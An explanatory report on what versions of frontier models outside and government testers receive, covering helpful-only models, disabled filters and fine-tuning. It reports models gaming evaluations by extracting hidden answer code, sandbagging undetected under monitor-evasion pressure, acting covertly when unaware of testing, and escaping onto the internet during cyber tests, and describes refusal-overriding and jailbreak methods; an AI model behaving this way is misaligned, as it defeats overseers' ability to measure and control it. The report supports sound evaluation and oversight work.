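# Do outside testers of frontier AI models get versions without safeguards, or versions they can fine-tune?

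## The versions of a model that a tester can be given

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also invite outside organisations to run tests. OpenAI has done this since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). What outside testers can find depends on which version of the model the company gives them. The public version declines many requests about weapons and hacking, and these refusals can make a dangerous capability appear absent when the model has it. Testers call this a false negative.

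The same OpenAI document names four private testers that appear repeatedly in developers' reports. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can finish on its own and how far it could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests knowledge of virology, and Irregular, a security company, tests skill at attacking computer systems. Two later arrivals, Transluce and Goodfire, agreed in November 2026 to assess models from inside OpenAI alongside METR and Apollo, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Goodfire specialises in analysing a model's internal workings.

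The British and American governments also run testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has no regulatory powers of its own. It has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American institute is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

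### How a released model is built

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and adjusts the weights after each error. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and computer code comes from this stage. The pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

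Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also collect ratings of its answers and adjust its weights to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Developers use the same techniques to train a model to refuse, rewarding it for declining harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is then part of the weights, so every copy of them has it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for usefulness and refusal together. In that case, training never produces a model that is fully useful but does not yet refuse, and a developer that wants one has to make it specially.

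The remaining safeguards are outside the model's weights. A classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published at the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a two-stage screening process for hacking requests. A detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which uses the detector's result in deciding whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

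Anthropic also applies controls at the account level. It keeps all traffic on its strongest class of models for 30 days to look for misuse, and it gives vetted organisations looser filters. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with strict classifiers, while vetted customers get Mythos, with some of those classifiers relaxed.

### Five versions that reports run together

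In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", which could describe several quite different things. The common label "pre-mitigation" is no more precise. Bowen and colleagues use it only for a model that refuses nothing. In wider use it means any version tested before some or all of its safeguards are in place, and "post-mitigation" means the version the public gets.

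A base model has only been pre-trained. It has not been trained to refuse requests or to be helpful, so it fails many tasks because it does not follow instructions. A low score on a long hacking task would therefore be very weak evidence that it lacks hacking skill. A tester can use a base model to find out what it learned from its training data, for example to check whether the developer's attempt to filter out dangerous texts worked.

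An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Checkpoints let a tester start before release and track how a capability grows from one copy to the next. A checkpoint may be weaker than the released model, and it may already have safeguards if the developer saved it after refusal training began. OpenAI gives outside testers models "intended to be public or production-ready" by default, and gives more access when it judges that a test requires it.

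A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers can use it to measure how much help a model could give an attacker if it didn't refuse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running an online influence campaign, the fully trained model kept refusing, so the test didn't show what it could do. The helpful-only version attempted the work but fell well short of running a campaign by itself.

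Helpful-only models are not perfectly helpful, though. The one Anthropic made from an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and the company suspects that faults such as badly wrong quantities may be more pronounced in it than in the finished model. Bowen and colleagues found that in Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a set of hacking tests, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests.

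Safeguards-off access means testers get the released model with its external filters disabled. The vocabulary is most misleading here, because the weights are unchanged and the model keeps its refusal training. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but reports in the same system card that it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. Refusals also lowered its scores on several biology tests, and for these Anthropic used scores from the helpful-only snapshot. Disabling the filters suits tests in areas where the model itself seldom refuses, and running the same test with filters on and then off isolates the filters' effect.

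Fine-tuning access lets a tester train the model further on their own data, usually through the developer's servers. The tester can train away the model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues did this with Meta's openly published Llama 3 models, which then refused much less and kept their accuracy on a chemistry test. The tester can also teach the model a skill, which removing filters cannot do, and so get closer to the most dangerous model a determined adversary could produce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists "unfiltered fine-tuning", which is broader than the access a commercial fine-tuning service gives if it rejects harmful training examples.

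Charnock and colleagues sort these permissions by how much of the model the tester can see or change, separately from the three overall levels of access they propose. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or fine-tuning on custom data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals. Checkpoints, helpful-only models and switchable classifiers all count as black-box access. A tester can therefore have black-box access to a model that refuses nothing, or deeper access to one that refuses nearly everything, so readers need a report to state both the depth of access and how much the model refuses.

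### Why a score on the released version is a floor

Suppose that a test gives no marks for a refusal. Let r be the share of questions that the model refuses, and a its accuracy on the questions it answers. Then

score = (1 − r) × a

In an invented example, a model faces 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses, refuses 70 (r = 0.7) and gets 24 of the other 30 right (a = 0.8). Its score is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. A second model refuses nothing and gets 24 of the 100 right, so it also scores 24%. If the questions were multiple choice with four options, guessing would score about 25%, so both models would appear to know little about the subject. Without refusals, the first model would score 80%, while the second would still score 24%.

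The 80% figure assumes that the answered questions are no easier than the refused ones. This may well be false, because safeguards target the most specific and dangerous requests, which are often the hardest. If the first model could answer only half of its 70 refused questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole test would be 59%. Its accuracy would be 24% if it could answer none of them correctly, and 94% if it could answer all of them. The true figure lies between the score and the score plus r, provided that removing the refusals does not make the model's existing answers worse.

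Bowen and colleagues supply real numbers of this kind. They had no stripped versions to test, so they estimated ability from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to dangerous knowledge but sound harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests closer to what a weapon-maker might ask, kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both showed 70–75% accuracy. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. By the formula, a test in the dangerous wording would put GPT-4o at about 35–38% and o1 at about 7–11%, although they knew roughly the same amount of chemistry. (The multiplication joins results from two question formats, so it illustrates the problem and measures nothing.)

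A tester who can count the refusals can divide them out and recover a, as long as r is moderate. As r approaches 1, hardly any answers are left to grade, and at r = 1 the score is zero whatever the model knows. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports this problem in models that had selected weights deleted. Some of them refused almost every request that touched on harmful content, even when asked only to recognise or explain it, so the tests couldn't show whether those abilities were intact. Anthropic deliberately produced a similar result in its June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5. With the classifiers set to block, it found that the model made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. r is also not stable across models. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, notes that classifier triggers on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5% between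 two Claude models, and a drop like that can raise a score with no change in ability.

If blocked requests go to a weaker model that gets a share b of them right, the score becomes (1 − r) × a + r × b, which is close to b when r is close to 1. Anthropic reports this outcome for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers fired consistently across every hacking evaluation, so its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and Anthropic left them out of the system card. A tester who did not know about the substitution would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5.1.

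Removing every refusal raises the lower bound on a model's measured ability, but the model may still be able to do more than the test shows. The accuracy a reflects only what the tester managed to bring out, and better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or further training might bring out more. Trying to bring out a model's full ability is called capability elicitation. A model might also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and then a is too low even when r is zero.

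### Which version suits which question

The case for testing a stripped version depends on who might one day use the model without its safeguards, and how.

| Threat or question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| Someone bypasses the public product's safeguards | Helpful-only model, for what the attacker would gain |
| Someone steals the weights | Helpful-only model, then fine-tuning, since a thief can train the weights further |
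| The developer publishes the weights | Fine-tuning without restrictions on the data |
| Customers fine-tune the model through a paid service | Fine-tuning with the service's own checks left on |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Released version, under attack |
| How does the product behave for ordinary users? | Released version |

Customer fine-tuning is a plausible threat. Bowen and colleagues reported in March 2025 that Google's cloud service let users fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data, and that several research teams had already got past the moderation on other fine-tuning services. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model, and server-side filters can't stop them. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss adversarially before release to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

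The released version is the right one for testing safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests, and over 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Neither group could have run these tests on a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards to break. Testers also need the released version to see how the product ordinarily behaves. The classifiers that stopped Fable 5 on every hacking test triggered in fewer than 5% of users' sessions on average. However, other attackers may succeed where testers failed, and new jailbreaks keep appearing, so Bowen and colleagues treat results on the released version as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do.

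Bowen and colleagues argue that the helpful-only model's ability and the released version's refusals together determine what a developer should do next, even though one good result could be enough to argue for safety. If the helpful-only model cannot do the dangerous thing, refusals hardly matter; if the released version reliably refuses, the hidden ability is out of reach. Suppose that 60% accuracy on their chemistry test were unacceptably high. Both o1 and GPT-4o exceed it, so a test of ability alone would treat them alike. But o1 mostly refuses, so OpenAI's priority would be to guard its weights and prevent malicious fine-tuning, while GPT-4o complies half the time and would need stronger safeguards before any deployment.

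But building a helpful-only model for testers creates a risk, because the model is itself dangerous and worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept this and propose strict security and restricted access, which seems right for a few well-equipped testers but becomes harder to guarantee as the number of testers grows. Bowen and colleagues' argument also concerns misuse by people. They concede that capability tests alone may offer limited insight if the worry is that a model will deceive its own developers, with or without the safeguards.

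## What published reports show independent testers received

### ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude, 2023

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4. The centre's testing team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help. The team called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed.

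*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of three models: a pre-release version of GPT-4 that OpenAI supplied to outside researchers, the version on sale from 14 March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The team built four agents by connecting models to a program that carried out their proposed actions on a virtual machine and returned the results. They gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to steal a real student's university login by email; the student had consented, and the testers intercepted the messages.

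OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often refused parts of these tasks. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a tester replaced that sentence with one in which the agent agreed to make a plan, and the model continued from there. This usually prevented further refusals. In one attempt at the email task, a GPT-4 agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions.

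Kinniment and colleagues meant these edits to show roughly what a model without refusal training could do, and hoped to learn a little about what criminals might achieve by fine-tuning a model. The edits were an easy substitute for a helpful-only model, but they work only if the tester can edit the model's output. This is harder with newer models that reason at length before answering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that standard black-box access does not let a tester edit that reasoning.

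The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The launch version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version, so the early test understated what the public model could do. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its GPT-4 system card, writing that ARC still needed to run experiments on the final version.

ARC Evals also tested Claude 2 before Anthropic released it in 2023. The team's paper covers only the older Claude v1.3, so it doesn't show which version of Claude 2 the testers had. Anthropic later said that working with METR had required substantial scientific and engineering support from its staff.

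### Google's Gemini tests and the short windows of 2024

There is no public sign that METR had special access to another unreleased model for the rest of 2023 or in early 2024. The large American developers did report outside red-teaming, in which experts spend some hours trying to get a model to behave harmfully. This takes much less work than a capability evaluation, which depends on tests that a specialist team has built over a long period.

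Google was the main exception. It shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and then Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups before release, but both models kept their safety training and testers could not fine-tune them. Google also kept the safety filters on for 1.0 Ultra, but let testers turn them down or off for 1.5 Pro.

The testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro used a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks", through a chat window and a programming interface. Google paid them and let them design their own methods. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week. They covered subjects that included hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google did not name the groups in its technical report. In its safety framework at the time, Google's only commitment on outside testing was to explore how to involve third parties.

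Keeping the safety training in place limited what these tests could show. If a tester with more access than the public can't get dangerous help from a model, that is fairly good evidence that ordinary users can't either, but a tester with the same access as the public may fail only because they had less time than a determined user would. The tests also couldn't estimate what a thief who stole the weights would gain.

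OpenAI resumed pre-release testing with outsiders during 2024. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles what developers and testers have published about how long such tests lasted. Its author gathered the entries with an AI model and spot-checked them, so the figures are good enough for comparison but less reliable than the original documents. Red-teamers of GPT-4o received snapshots from different stages of training, with safety measures complete to varying degrees. METR had access to o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six. These were OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. For GPT-4.5, in February 2025, METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days.

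A week is a short time for this work because testers have to connect their tools to a new model, learn how best to prompt it, and rerun tests that broke. A tester given a model without safeguards but little time may still underestimate its capabilities, so the record should include the length of access as well as the version.

### Checking OpenAI's account of GPT-5

In its November 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI wrote that it gives testers production-ready models by default and is cautious about deeper access because that requires strict security. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it wrote that organisations testing cybersecurity and biology had used the model both with and without safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

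The biology part of this account matches OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). SecureBio tested both gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, and a helpful-only version of it. It ran each evaluation ten times and also had people probe the models by hand on hazardous topics. On the longer tasks, the version with mitigations refused every prompt, so SecureBio had only the helpful-only version's answers to grade. The helpful-only checkpoint is labeled July 26, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. If the label is the date OpenAI made the checkpoint, SecureBio had it for at most 12 days before release.

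The cybersecurity part is harder to confirm. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, gave the model 50 turns at each hacking challenge and used techniques meant to bring out its full ability. Neither OpenAI's card nor Irregular's own short account, *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, specifies which version Irregular had. The only evidence that it had a version without mitigations is OpenAI's general statement three months later, which does not name Irregular. That statement very probably covers Irregular, because its evaluation is the only outside one in the card's section on hacking ability.

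Even so, readers can't tell which version produced the published scores. Irregular's average success rate of 49% on simulated network attacks is only a lower bound on the model's ability if the model was refusing some requests, but a much better estimate if it had no mitigations.

Apollo Research also had a helpful-only version of GPT-5, although its work, testing for deception, falls outside the two fields that OpenAI named in November. It ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples in total, and OpenAI limited how quickly it could request the model's reasoning. A helpful-only model is useful here for a different reason than in biology. Apollo Research argues that safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive or seek power without removing it, and that a version with less of this training could expose it.

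METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 and could see its reasoning traces in some assessments. It used another model, o4-mini, to check 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and found no clear evidence. OpenAI describes METR's work as a test of gpt-5-thinking and does not mention a helpful-only version. METR may not have needed one, because its main tests are software tasks, which are unlikely to trigger refusals.

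METR also relied on information that it could not check. It gave OpenAI a list of the assumptions behind its conclusions, and OpenAI made statements supporting them. One assumption was that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities in the model, and another was that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Relying on a developer's word in this way seems reasonable when the risk is low and the margin is wide. METR expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous levels of ability.

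OpenAI also gave some individuals models with their safeguards removed. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks on a computer, a panel of biology experts tried their own weapon scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used these structured opinions alongside test scores.

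### OpenAI's later models

Three testers published reports on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, and together these give the clearest picture so far of testers' access to any model. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model with the external filters also turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists several checkpoints, including the launch candidate and a railfree version of it.

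Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without "the cyber-related mitigations used for deployment", according to its report *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. This could mean that Irregular received the same railfree model, or that it received the ordinary model, still trained to refuse, with the hacking classifiers switched off. Irregular warned readers not to treat its results as a measure of how the public version could be misused.

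This was an improvement for METR on the previous year, when the published record showed only partial access to GPT-5's reasoning and no helpful-only version. METR still could not firmly measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and removing refusals had no bearing on this problem.

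Access to reasoning may also be losing some of its value. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without being caught. Reading all of Astra's reasoning therefore gives a tester less protection against sandbagging than reading GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Irregular tested Astra on the same three sets of hacking challenges as its predecessor, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Apollo also tested Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

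Models with lowered safeguards could become harder for outside testers to get. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had reached the public internet and acted outside their limits during two external cybersecurity evaluations. Irregular, which ran one of them, paused its evaluations. OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses requests to lower safeguards or connect a model to the internet. It also said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing, so the review may change the conditions of testers' access more than how much access they get.

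### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

The published record on Anthropic's models has more detail about how long outside testers had than about which versions they received. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025. Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and Anthropic described its arrangements with outside testers as "fairly short notice". These details come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, whose entries on these tests don't specify whether either tester had a helpful-only model.

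Too little time can prevent an assessment whichever version a tester receives, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A developer could truthfully report that Apollo had received the model before release, but the public would learn nothing from that report about whether the model was deceptive.

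Anthropic makes helpful-only models for its own tests, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the lack of a suitable model can't explain any gap between what inside and outside testers receive. Some customers also get looser safeguards, as when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026, before Mythos 5.1. But a partner using Mythos 5 for its own security work is not an independent tester and has no duty to report what the model can do.

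The difference between inside and outside access is clearest in work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it openly in 0.8%. A tester who could read only the model's words would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research uses the example to argue that outside testers should get access equivalent to what a developer's own team relies on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

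Apollo has had unusually deep access at least once, in a joint research project with OpenAI where Apollo could directly edit the reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test, the share of runs in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. OpenAI has not made this access a normal part of testing before release.

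In the same May 2026 article, Apollo Research describes access as voluntary for developers and asks for, as a minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with reduced mitigations. It also reports working with all the frontier developers on tests before release, so its request suggests that developers do not routinely provide these things. This evidence is indirect, but it covers companies whose own reports contain little on the subject.

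Those companies include Google, Meta and xAI. METR lists Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4 among the models it evaluated in mid-2025, along with Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. METR's *Progress Report* does not specify whether the developers provided anything beyond the public product. SecureBio ran Grok 4 on its biology question sets as a comparison for GPT-5, which it could have done with an ordinary account. The main evidence of outside capability testing of Meta's models is Apollo's general statement about frontier developers, which does not describe the version tested.

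SecureBio has had to grade some models only on the questions they did not refuse. In a report on two pre-release checkpoints, it compared their scores with those of other models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which both refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. At a 90% refusal rate, only a tenth of the questions could be graded. GPT-5.4's refusals suggest that OpenAI does not supply a version without safeguards for every comparison.

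According to published reports, OpenAI has given private testers more access than any other developer has. SecureBio, Apollo and METR have each received a helpful-only version of at least one of its models. Google's documented offer in 2024 was narrower, because testers could switch off filters but the model they tested was still trained to refuse. Part of this difference may be that OpenAI has disclosed more. It has described its arrangements in detail, and three of its testers have published their own reports on the same model.

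### The record, and how to read its gaps

In the table below, "not stated" means that the source in the last column describes the test without giving that detail. It should not be read as "refused", because developers also leave out many details about the tests that have nothing to do with access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares several system cards with a checklist of what a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable items, at least in part, for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

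Testers are also not free to publish the missing details. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, and METR understood it to be a check for confidential information. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. A tester in this position might be unable to disclose that it received a model without safeguards, or that it asked for one and didn't get it.

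Some testers may never have asked for such access, because their tests seldom provoke refusals. In other cases the answer is in a different document, as with Irregular and GPT-5. Showing that a developer refused access would require a record of the request and the reply, and testers and developers rarely publish either. The clearest documented limits are Google's decisions on the two Gemini models, OpenAI's cap on Apollo's access to GPT-5's reasoning, and METR's access to that reasoning in only some of its assessments.

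| Date | Model | Tester | Version received | Classifiers | Reasoning visible | Days of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | ARC Evals | Pre-release and launch versions; testers overrode refusals | Not stated | Yes, in the output | Not stated | Kinniment and colleagues |
| 2023 | Claude v1.3 | ARC Evals | Trained to refuse; testers overrode refusals | Not stated | Yes, in the output | Not stated | Kinniment and colleagues |
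| 2023–24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Unnamed groups | Safety-trained | On | Not stated | Not stated | Google's public account |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Safety-trained checkpoint | Testers could switch filters off | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini and o1-preview | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 12 and 6 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
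| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 7 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | 7 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 15 (OpenAI) or about 21 (METR) | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
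| Mid-2025 | Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok 4 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | METR, progress report |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | gpt-5-thinking; no helpful-only version mentioned | Not stated | In some assessments | About 21 | OpenAI, system card |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | SecureBio | With mitigations, and helpful-only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, system card |
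| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Apollo Research | With mitigations, and helpful-only | Not stated | Yes, rate-limited | Not stated | OpenAI, system card |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Irregular | Probably with and without mitigations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Under 7 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
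| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 14 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | Not stated | Not stated | Under 12 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | Not stated | Not stated | 8 | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
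| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint, and helpful-only | Off for the helpful-only version | Yes, raw | Not stated | METR |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Several checkpoints, one helpful-only | Off for the helpful-only version | Not stated | Not stated | SecureBio |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | Without the public version's cyber mitigations; refusal training not stated | Probably off for hacking | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular |

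### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies are now expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

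Embedding testers in a company addresses some problems that access to any version of a model can't. METR worries that future models may learn to evade a developer's monitoring, and that an outside tester can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could study sensitive details of a training run and publish only a conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets.

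It isn't clear yet whether embedded evaluators will get helpful-only models, which answer every request. Evaluators inside the company should at least find it easier to learn which versions the internal teams use and to ask for the same ones. But a right to inspect records and talk to staff doesn't by itself include a right to run a helpful-only model.

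## What government testing institutes received

Governments depend on the goodwill of AI companies much as private testers do. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and the American centre also works through voluntary agreements. Access involves several separate permissions, although news coverage tends to treat it as one. An institute can get a model before release without getting a version that has fewer safeguards, and it can get both without being free to publish what it finds.

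### Britain's first year of testing

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. By 5 February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to an AISI progress report. But journalists reported during 2024 that companies had not given the institute pre-release access. Both accounts could be true, because testing could have begun with one company while the others withheld access.

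The institute published its first results on 20 May 2024. AISI (2024) covered the hacking, chemistry, biology and agent abilities of leading models and how well their safeguards worked. By October the institute had published results for four language models and carried out "several" pre-release tests. It listed these as separate achievements, and its first public report on a named model's pre-release test came in November. For most of its first year, the institute was probably testing unreleased models without publishing what it found.

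In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (24 October 2024), UK AISI said that an independent evaluator needs a helpful-only version of each model alongside the version that the company will deploy, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and an interface for fine-tuning. AISI considered it essential to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. Without that, a tester can't judge how dangerous the model could be or whether its safeguards are sufficient.

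AISI did not report which companies had met these requirements, but its testing methods suggest that some had not. It listed breaking models' safeguards as one of the ways it was then exploring their abilities, and explained that a tester might have to bypass the safeguards to assess those abilities. A tester with a helpful-only model would seldom need to do this. AISI also said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to perform as well as a motivated attacker might.

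The institute also wanted more time, and planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days to run and one to two weeks to check and report. Tests with manual work on prompting and attack methods would take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, could take several weeks. On that schedule, the six days METR had with o1-preview the same autumn would have covered little more than the automated tests.

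To gain time, AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", a similar model available earlier. It acknowledged that nobody had yet defined how similar the proxy had to be. ARC Evals had already faced this problem with its early version of GPT-4.

AISI also asked companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests, since a developer that keeps the questions could, even by accident, train a later model on them. In return, it described its own security measures, which included using code names for each company and test and telling staff groups only what they needed to know. It accepted that an evaluator's work might produce a system more dangerous than the original, which is the main reason a developer might hesitate to allow fine-tuning.

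### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes agreed on 2 April 2024 to test models together and to share access to them. They published a report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. AISI describes both as pre-deployment evaluations, meaning that the companies let the two governments test the models before release.

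AISI did not specify in its summaries of the two reports which versions the companies supplied. It had published its requirements only weeks earlier, but that is poor evidence that the institutes had helpful-only models. The version matters particularly for o1, because the ordinary model refused most of the openly dangerous chemistry requests in Bowen and colleagues' tests.

### Testing the safeguards themselves, 2025

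FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the American institute's voluntary agreements and model evaluations would continue after it became CAISI in June 2025. Much of the joint work made public that year concerned safeguards. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on 13 September and highlighted the "deep system access" the developers provided. He adds that by early October both companies had given their own accounts of voluntary work with UK AISI and CAISI.

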